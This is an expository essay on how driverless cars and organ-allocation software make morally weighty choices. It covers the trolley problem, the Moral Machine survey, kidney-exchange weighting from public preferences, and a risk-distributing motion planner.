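# Moral Decisions by Machines in Driving and Healthcare Allocation: Predicting and Judging the Outcomes

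## How a machine makes a moral choice without moral reasoning

Driverless cars and medical allocation software make choices that protect some people and leave others at risk. A driverless car picks a path and a speed many times a minute, and each path divides the danger of a crash slightly differently among passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers. Hospitals use software for triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need treatment. Transplant services use an allocation score, a number that ranks patients when there are too few donor organs. Philosophers, engineers, doctors and lawyers who write about these systems argue mostly about the moral outcome, which is whom a system helps, harms or puts at risk, judged apart from how the system made its choice.

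*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) simulated a car stuck behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic, both with and without ethical constraints in the driving software. The car began 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist at current speeds, a figure engineers call time to collision. Without the constraints, the car steered slightly to one side. Its path no longer ran through the cyclist, so time to collision jumped to infinity, and the car immediately tried to overtake, closing to an uncomfortably small gap. With the constraints, it stayed back for the whole run. Both versions determined the gap, and therefore how much danger the cyclist would bear to save the passengers a short wait, without any step for working out what a driver owes a cyclist.

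In healthcare, suppose two patients need a liver and only one is available. The transplant service uses blood tests to estimate each patient's chance of dying within three months without a transplant, and it offers the liver to the patient at higher risk. The formula has no term for fairness. But if the service had ranked patients by expected years of life gained, the other patient, who is younger and less ill, might have come first. The people who wrote the formula chose urgency over benefit, and the service applies that choice to every liver it allocates.

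### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) offers terms for classifying systems like these. The weakest kind is the ethical-impact agent, a machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Examples are an aircraft alarm that warns of approaching ground and a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many situations, work out what to do when principles conflict, and act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

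Moor wrote before today's language models and did not discuss organ scores, but most of the systems in these two fields fit his scheme fairly well. A fixed scoring rule, such as the liver formula, is an implicit ethical agent, because the people who wrote it built in a view about who should have priority. A trained predictor, which is software that learns from past records to estimate something like a patient's chance of collapse, may be only an ethical-impact agent. Its designers required its errors to be small and perhaps required nothing else. If they also require, say, that it work equally well for men and women, it becomes an implicit ethical agent.

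A motion planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It belongs in the same category as the aircraft alarm, although it has many more settings. Even a planner with a penalty for injuring pedestrians is better read as implicit than as handling ethical information, because it adds that number to the total in the same way as the penalty for harsh braking.

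Language models, which are trained on text and answer in words, are hard to classify. When asked which of two patients should get the liver, a model can name the competing principles, weigh them and defend an answer. This looks like explicit moral reasoning. It may even pass Moor's proposed test, which compares a machine's justifications with those of good human decision-makers. But passing would not show that the written reasons produced the choice.

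The differences matter in practice because the four systems fail in different ways. Anyone can see a fixed rule's priorities in its formula. A predictor's faults are in its training records, a planner's appear when its settings are applied to a situation nobody anticipated, and a language model may change its answer when the question is reworded. Moor thought that stopping at implicit agents was "to be content with too little". But the car and the liver score are implicit agents, so any moral content they have came from their designers.

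### Four places where moral content enters

That content can enter a system through what it detects, what it predicts, what it optimises and what its designers forbid.

| Where it enters | Driving | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| What the system detects | A small child is harder for sensors to pick out than an adult | A patient who never had the blood test gives the score nothing to read |
| What it predicts | How likely a pedestrian is to step off the kerb | How likely a patient is to die without a transplant |
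| What it optimises | The lowest risk for the car itself, or for everyone nearby | The most transplants, or the most years of life gained |
| What its designers forbid | Crossing a red light, however much time it would save | Using a patient's ability to pay |

Detection comes first because no later step can make up for a person the system missed. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, traces unequal treatment by driverless cars to sensors, data and algorithms. Small people are physically harder for sensors to detect, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Unless testers break results down, for example by skin tone or body size, a good average can hide these differences. Hölzer adds that current cars cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. They therefore could not reliably follow a rule to spare the young,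 even if that rule were justified.

Prediction introduces proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. Cost of care is a common proxy for need of care, but it understates need wherever sick people have trouble getting to a doctor, because their bills are low. Time to collision can mislead in the same way. In the cyclist simulation, it was infinite, the safest possible value, just as the car began to squeeze past the cyclist.

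A system's objective, or cost function, is the quantity its designers build it to maximise or minimise. For a car this is often risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, but designers must still choose whose risk to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared planners that minimised risk from different road users' points of view. The planner that balanced everyone's risk lowered the total most, though it slightly increased the risk to the car itself. Some developers train the software to copy human drivers instead of writing a risk objective, a method that Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, criticise for lacking an ethical framework. The software's objective is then to match recorded driving, including the drivers' habits around cyclists.

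Setting a threshold, the predicted value above which a system acts, is a moral choice, as setting the objective is, although it looks like a technical one. Say a hospital's software calls a doctor when a patient's predicted chance of collapse, *p*, passes 10 per cent. Let *M* be the harm of missing a patient who does collapse and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Calling the doctor makes sense when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the two sides are equal when *p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*). With a threshold of 10 per cent, *M* is nine times *F*, so the hospital is treating one missed patient as being as bad as nine false alarms, though possibly nobody there has discussed this ratio. A car that brakes when the probability of a person ahead passes a set value involves the same kind of ratio, between the harm of failing to brake for a person and the harm of stopping hard for a plastic bag.

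A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, whatever it would gain on its objective. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, draws a similar distinction between invariant goals, which an agent must respect the whole time, and transient goals, which it pursues only until it reaches them. A car needs both kinds, because with constraints alone it could stay parked forever, and with a destination alone it could drive through anything. Gibea and Uszkai match cost functions to utilitarianism, because it adds up good and bad results, and constraints to deontology, because it rules some acts out. A car that assigns a very high cost to running a red light will still run it if the gain is large enough, whereas a constraint would prevent this even when the car should go through.

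### No agreed mathematics of morality

Engineers cannot look up the right objective for a machine's moral choices, because moral reasoning has no precise framework that most people accept. *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) contrasts this with other kinds of reasoning. Computers can use logic to prove theorems, probability theory to reason under uncertainty, and game theory to reason about strategy, which is how software came to beat the best human poker players. Conitzer thinks a comparable framework for moral reasoning is unlikely to arrive soon. Much of ethics consists of showing how simple candidate rules fail. For instance, a crude rule of maximising total welfare would require a surgeon to kill a patient with a minor illness and share out the organs among patients who would otherwise die.

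Conitzer's main example of the practical consequences is kidney exchange, where software already matches donors with patients. Finding the largest possible number of transplants is a hard computing problem, but a clearly defined one. It is less clear whether that number is the right thing to maximise. Perhaps the patients' age and general health should count too, or even whether they have dependants or a criminal record.

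Conitzer doubts that the computing can be left to software and the ethics to a committee. The number of possible sets of matches grows exponentially, so no committee can look at them all and the software has to draw up a shortlist. To do that, it needs some standard for a good set, and the committee never considers the sets the software leaves out. Conitzer finds it most promising for now to have software learn from human moral judgements, though those judgements are imperfect.

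### What a chosen path does not reveal

Sifakis argues that even if the moral content comes from outside the machine, an observer cannot infer it from what the machine does. A car's path in a dilemma does not show whether its software registered the alternatives, compared their consequences or represented the situation as a dilemma at all. The path may come from a statistical association learned in training or from a fixed rule, or it may be arbitrary.

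Sifakis puts the point in logical notation. Write knows(*x*, *p*) when agent *x* has the proposition *p* recorded in its knowledge base, whether or not *p* is true, and may(*x*, *a*) when the norms recorded there permit *x* to do *a*. An agent that knowingly breaks a norm then satisfies

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*))

and an agent that breaks it without having the prohibition on record satisfies

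does(*x*, *a*) ∧ ¬knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*)).

To an observer, both cases look like a car running a red light. Only someone with access to the car's knowledge base can tell them apart, and current systems generally do not hold their knowledge in a form that anyone can inspect. Good behaviour does not show what the car knows either. If an outside mechanism blocks a forbidden manoeuvre, the car has not shown that it recognises the prohibition. Sifakis applies the same reasoning to a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck. The crash was a safety failure, not evidence that the system made an ethical decision.

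Whether a machine reasons morally hardly matters for judging a single outcome, since a cyclist faces the same danger however the software reached its decision. It matters a good deal for predicting the next case. If a car avoids a child in a test because it has learned to steer round bright clothing, an assessor has little reason to expect it to do the same at dusk. The same problem applies to language models, because a written justification is also behaviour, which a model could produce without moral reasoning. Moor would accept persuasive justifications as evidence of competence, much as people do with each other, and pointed out that a chess program can play well without being conscious. Sifakis would want to examine how the system works internally. Moor's standard seems good enough for cases like those already tested, but much weaker for cases nobody thought of.

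### The trolley problem and its limits

Much of the writing on driverless cars starts from an obvious moral dilemma. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a tram's brakes fail and the driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, philosophers use such pairs to find out what matters besides the number of deaths. In the version for cars, the software must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online survey, put dilemmas of this type to millions of people. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for an ethics component in driving software, still treats every imminent collision as a trolley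 problem in some form.

*Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022) compared academic papers with companies' reports and found that trolley cases dominated the papers, while the reports did not address them beyond hinting at extreme situations. In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre recalled being surprised that lab meetings were spent on how a car should approach a crosswalk.

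Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains the mismatch through the mathematics that such a car would probably use, a partially observed Markov decision process. The car can't observe the full state of the road because its sensors have limited range and other vehicles block the view. It works from a belief, a set of probabilities over the states the road might be in. It acts, receives a new observation and a reward or penalty, updates the belief and acts again. It learns a policy, a rule that maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy collects the most reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards counting for less. Unlike a trolley driver, who makes one choice and knows how it will end, the car makes a long series of choices on uncertain information, and each one changes what it can do next. Roff adds that engineers could not simply train the car on trolley cases, because they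 would first have to tell it which answer was right.

Others doubt that a car would ever face a forced choice it could act on. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that such dilemmas are likely only at speeds where the car would probably lack the control to choose. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of tyre grip and the limits on what the car can know.

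The best defence of trolley cases grants nearly all of this. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist and is still useful for real ones. Keeling then sets out the standard model of choice under risk. The car has a credence cr(*w*) in each way *w* the world might be, and a utility *u* for the outcome of each action in each of those worlds. It should take the action with the largest value of

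Σ cr(*w*) × *u*(outcome of the action in *w*).

When the credence in one world is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum reduces to a single utility, as in a trolley case. The rare forced choice is therefore a limiting case of the ordinary spreading of risk, and the same *u* applies to both. In ordinary traffic, the effects of *u* are small but add up. If passing closer raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from one in ten million to two in ten million, no single pass looks like a moral problem, but a fleet that makes a hundred million passes can expect to hit ten more cyclists.

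Keeling uses trolley cases to test what the utility function *u* should contain. In one, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, and the crowd will die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but deflecting the skid. If only harm counted, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling presumes that it may brake. If so, *u* should also include the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The argument won't persuade readers who don't share this intuition, and the example doesn't show whether a car could detect such a skid in time. Because trolley cases contain no probabilities, they also don't address how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to one, which every planner has to decide.

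## Asking people what the machine should do

Conitzer proposes that software learn from human moral judgements, which leaves the designer to decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Researchers have tried this for driving and kidney allocation, nearly always by showing people two outcomes on a screen and having them pick one. Turning the answers into a setting for a car or a transplant programme takes several more steps, most of which also involve moral choices.

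### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest survey of this kind ran on the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a driverless car with failed brakes. The car would kill one group of up to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The twenty characters included a baby in a pushchair, a homeless person, a female doctor, a criminal and a cat.

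The researchers varied nine factors. Six described the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three described the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one generated at random. About 26 million dilemmas were possible, too many to tally the answers to each one, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many attributes at once and estimates the effect of each separately.

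The estimate is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance of a choice when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. For age it is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly).

Suppose people answer 1,000 dilemmas with young characters on one side and elderly characters on the other. In half of them, the young are in the car's path, and people spare them in 350 of 500 cases. In the other half, the elderly are in its path, and people spare the young in 395 of 500 cases. The young survive 745 times and the elderly 255 times, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. The counts are invented, but 0.49 is the value the researchers found for age.

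The estimate is sound only if answers do not depend on which dilemmas came before or on which side of the screen a group appeared. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions and found that the effects were stable. They compared legal with illegal crossing only among pedestrians, because passengers are not crossing the road.

An AMCE of 0.49 in favour of the young means that they are favoured over the elderly in about three quarters of choices, not that 49 per cent of people would spare them. It could come from a population in which everyone favours the young about three times in four, or from one in which three quarters of people always favour the young and the rest always favour the elderly. A designer would want to know which, because following the average in the second population would overrule a large minority.

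Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also clearly favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their nine AMCEs. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. Respondents in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had stronger preferences for the young and for women than respondents elsewhere, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

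Most of these are differences of degree. Japan had the weakest preference of the 130 countries for sparing the larger group. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives Japan's AMCE as 0.374, which means that Japanese respondents still spared the larger group in about 69 per cent of such dilemmas.

Respondents from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents favored high-status characters more strongly. The researchers suggest that people who live with inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences. Even if so, that is little reason to program cars to favor high-status people.

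Most visitors who filled in the optional questionnaire were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the US answers to match census figures, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small effect for passengers against pedestrians. Reweighting helps with age and income, but it cannot correct for whatever draws people to a website about fatal choices by self-driving cars.

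The format of the dilemmas matters more. Every character's identity and fate was certain, whereas a real car has to estimate both. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that forcing a choice produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. The website had no option to ignore age or status, although visitors could get much the same effect by always keeping the car on course. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did. The original AMCEs therefore show which way people lean when they have to discriminate, but they are poor evidence that people want cars to discriminate. Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

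### Approving of a car and buying it

Even when a majority gives a clear answer, its members may not want to live with it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people outside. In one, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

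Participants then said how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for one that would protect its passengers at all costs. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different programs three times, based on how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of buying.

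This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by opting out of an arrangement that they want everyone else to keep. The usual remedy is regulation, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a rule might increase deaths overall by delaying the switch to safer cars. If driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent ten more, the rule would take a century to make up for delaying the switch by one year.

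The purchase figures are too uncertain to fully support the argument based on them. Participants in 2015 were guessing about a product that nobody could buy, and the researchers warned that opinion might shift. The questions also assume private ownership, but a passenger who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its settings. Still, the gap between what participants called moral and what they said they would buy is large, and a designer who asks only what is moral will miss it.

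### From choices between patients to weights

AI researchers working on kidney transplants have gone further towards putting survey answers into working software. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, so two transplants will take place whichever one the software picks. Standard software picks arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using public opinion to make the choice in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

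The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. Age drew 80 answers in favour, though the instructions had used it as an example, which probably raised the number. Health-related behaviour drew 53, general health 44, and whether a patient had dependants 18. The researchers kept only the top three.

Each attribute had two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. For each pair, a new group of 289 people chose who should get the only kidney.

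To turn the choices into weights, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest and gives every contestant a score *p*. The probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

In the researchers' illustration, 100 people compare each pair among three patients. They choose *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so *a* can have a score of 1. The best fit then gives *b* 0.57 and *c* 0.40, and the model predicts 64, 71 and 59 wins. The predictions are close but not exact because two adjustable scores must fit three results.

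The real survey produced these weights:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Past skin cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past skin cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Past skin cancer | 0.003 |

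The adapted software runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*, without using the weights. The second finds the set of exchanges with the greatest total weight, under the constraint that at least *Q* patients receive a kidney. A patient with a weight of 1 therefore cannot displace two patients with weights of 0.003. Freedman and colleagues added this constraint because they had not asked anyone to compare groups of different sizes.

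They then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each version of the software. Both versions found matches for about 62 per cent of pairs. The standard version matched all eight kinds of patient at roughly that rate, while the adapted one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind.

Almost all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Easier pairs usually found a match under either version. So a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of a match fell much more if he had type O blood than if he had an easily matched type. None of the 289 people surveyed had chosen this difference, since the survey did not include blood type.

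Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, object that the weights show how likely people are to choose one patient over another, not how much more saving that patient is worth. For example, the top patient's weight is about four times the second patient's, which means that around 81 per cent of people would choose the first. The objection is right, but it hardly affects this use of the weights, because in a tie-break nearly all that matters is their order. When Freedman and colleagues swapped in evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the software matched almost the same patients. If a designer let the software trade the weights off against the number of transplants, their size would matter a great deal, and the survey could not justify it.

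### Letting models of voters vote

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted survey answers to settle the whole choice, by building a model of each respondent and letting the models vote. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people. Their method describes each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, *x*, such as how many girls or elderly men are in the group and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter *i* has a matching list of weights, *β*ᵢ, and the voter's utility for an outcome is the sum of each number times its weight, *β*ᵢ · *x*. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely. It then averages the weights of all *N* voters:

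*β̄* = (1/*N*) Σ *β*ᵢ.

All this happens in advance, because a car with failing brakes has no time to poll a million models. It then only has to compute *β̄* · *x* for each option and pick the option with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given their model of how people choose, most common voting rules would accept the same option. They intended the method only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what it should do.

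On 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1 per cent. However, these figures only measure how well the average matches the models, and the models may not represent the voters accurately. The typical voter had answered about 14 questions, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with only ten weights per voter, 30 answers gave the right winner 84 per cent of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92 per cent.

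Averaging also has a cost for minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified population in which all members of the majority share one set of weights and all members of a minority, a fraction *α* of the population, share another. Picture each set as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle *φ* between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree about which of two outcomes is better. The averaged arrow lies between them, at an angle *ψ* from the majority's, where

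tan *ψ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*).

The minority wins a share *ψ*/*φ* of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30 per cent, *ψ* is about 23 degrees when the arrows are at right angles, so the minority wins 26 per cent of disputes, a little under its share. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, *ψ* is about 19 degrees and the minority wins only one dispute in eight. When the groups want nearly opposite things, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and barely turns it. A minority therefore has less influence the more it disagrees with the majority, even though it then has more reason to care about the outcome.

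In this population, a majority vote on each case would be even harsher on the smaller group than averaging is, because the larger group would win every time. Whether averaging is unfair therefore depends on what it is compared with, and Feffer and colleagues compare it with proportional influence.

Their other result is more worrying for a public consultation. If people know how the software will use their answers, the majority can exaggerate to cancel out the minority's influence. When a 30 per cent minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the majority need only tilt its reported arrow 25 degrees further from the minority's for the average to match what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups settle on fixed answers that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. Following the answer of one respondent chosen at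 random would give each group influence in proportion to its size and remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would also mean telling a bereaved family that the car had followed a randomly chosen stranger's opinion.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports signs of the bias towards the majority beyond the two-group model. In a small experiment with real Moral Machine answers, a single model trained on everyone's pooled choices leaned towards majority opinions.

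### Answers that change and people who cannot decide

All these methods treat a person's answers as stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs recurred across sessions, with their details reordered so that participants were less likely to notice.

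Three of the repeated pairs were easy. Nearly everyone agreed on them, and in the larger study people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants split 53 to 47 on this pair, and on average each person departed from their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time.

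Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. This rate cannot exceed 50 per cent, because a person's usual answer is the one they gave more often. Careless clicking does not seem to explain the changes, because people in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to correct it less than 2 per cent of the time. Changes were more common on pairs that people found difficult.

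How much it matters that people change their answers depends on the method. In a large survey the changes may cancel out, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect, though Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether group averages move. They did find that a statistical model fitted to a person's answers in one session could make significantly different predictions from a model fitted to the same person's answers in another. A model based on a single survey of each person may therefore reflect that person's mood at the time.

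In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people explained aloud their choices about who should get a kidney. They used different rules of thumb, sometimes changed their minds and sometimes lacked confidence in their decisions. Researchers can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers, a technique called active learning. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), however, the technique's value depends on how well researchers have estimated the variation in people's answers.

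Some people have no preference to report. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent.

Neither of the obvious ways of handling those 275 answers reproduces the result from the group that had to choose. That group gave the more popular patient 83 per cent of its votes. Discarding the 275 answers gives that patient 89 per cent, and counting each as half a vote for each patient gives 77 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences were statistically significant. So seeing the patients as equal does not fully explain why people chose to flip a coin. They may have found both patients too deserving to turn away, thought each better in a different respect,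 or wanted no part in the decision, but a survey without a coin-flip button would record all of them as having a preference.

### Whether a preference gives permission

Better surveys could fix some of these problems, but the bioethicist John Harris thinks no survey could do what the Moral Machine researchers want. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he breaks their argument into steps. Researchers find out what the public prefers and use this to claim popular acceptance and to reassure buyers and manufacturers. They then presume that the public's agreement confers a moral licence, and that this licence permits manufacturers to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris rejects every step. The crucial one is the move from agreement to licence, because a majority can prefer something unjust or illegal, and the person the car hits may not have agreed to anything.

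Survey respondents favoured executives over homeless people, but it would be absurd to treat this as a reason for a car to do so. Their much stronger preference for the young conflicts with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age.

Awad and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that their self-selected sample should not be the final word on what societies want. They argued that policymakers need the results because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and that a government that refuses to give children special protection should know it will have to explain itself when a child dies. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on the public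 being right. But they also end the article by hoping for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", so the view Harris criticizes does appear in it.

The objection is strongest when survey answers determine who is harmed, as they would in Noothigattu and colleagues' system when the law doesn't settle the choice. It is weakest when regulators use the answers only to anticipate public anger. Freedman and colleagues' tie-break falls in between. They did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any weights that were used. Wider consultation would make the process fairer but would not answer Harris's question. When two sets of transplants are equally large, the software has to pick one. Picking arbitrarily at least avoids disadvantaging anyone for their age or drinking, so a hospital would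 need a better reason than the preferences of 289 people to use weights instead.

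## Setting a driving system's objective: who bears the risk

People in the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan preferred to buy cars that protect their own passengers, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to build them. In everyday traffic, such a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist would move slightly away from the lorry, which could crush it, and towards the cyclist, who could do it little damage. Somebody has to decide how the car divides that space, even if only by leaving it to whatever the software learns.

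Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a formula for distributing risk among road users. Ten times a second, their motion planner samples many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each path would impose on each road user. It then discards the paths that are too dangerous, gives each remaining path a penalty score, and follows the one with the lowest score until the next round. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the planner in more detail and tests it further.

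### From sampled paths to a risk for each person

A neural network predicts where every other road user will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a cloud of probability, densest at the most likely position and thinning out in a bell curve around it. The probability of a collision, *p*, is the part of the cloud that falls inside the area the car would occupy at that moment:

*p* ≈ ∬ *f*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*,

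where *f* is the density of the cloud. A person the sensors have missed has no cloud and adds nothing to the risk of any path.

The clouds can also extend over kerbs and through walls. When part of a cyclist's cloud lies inside a building, that probability is missing from the road, and the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used the same network in a later planner and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. When a prediction broke an acceleration limit, the later planner instead assumed that the road user would keep the same speed and rate of turn.

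For each possible collision, the planner also estimates the harm, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with how abruptly the crash would change a road user's velocity. If road users 1 and 2 have masses *m* and speeds *v*, and *α* is the angle between their directions, the change for road user 1 is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*).

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The car and cyclist are heading the same way, so the square root is the difference in speed, 9 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 8.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

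A logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, converts this change into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)).

The result is the probability of an injury of level 3 or worse on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, and *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, so the same jolt counts as more harmful to someone not protected by a vehicle body.

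Several moral choices went into the curve. In line with German and EU guidance, the planner ignores age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to rank death against a lifelong disability, and they overrode one of their statistical results. In the crash records, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than the same impact on the other side, because the driver's side is occupied more often. A planner that used this result would have protected front-seat passengers less than drivers, so they treated the two sides as equal.

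The risk to road user *i* from a given path is the largest value that probability times harm reaches along it:

*R*ᵢ = max over time of *p*ᵢ(*t*) × *H*ᵢ(*t*).

### A ceiling on risk

The planner first checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk, *R*max. If any paths stay at or below the limit, it chooses among them by weighing risk together with comfort and progress towards the destination. If none do, it considers every path again but counts only risk. *R*max is therefore a constraint that the planner drops when no path satisfies it, because a car already in serious danger still needs a path.

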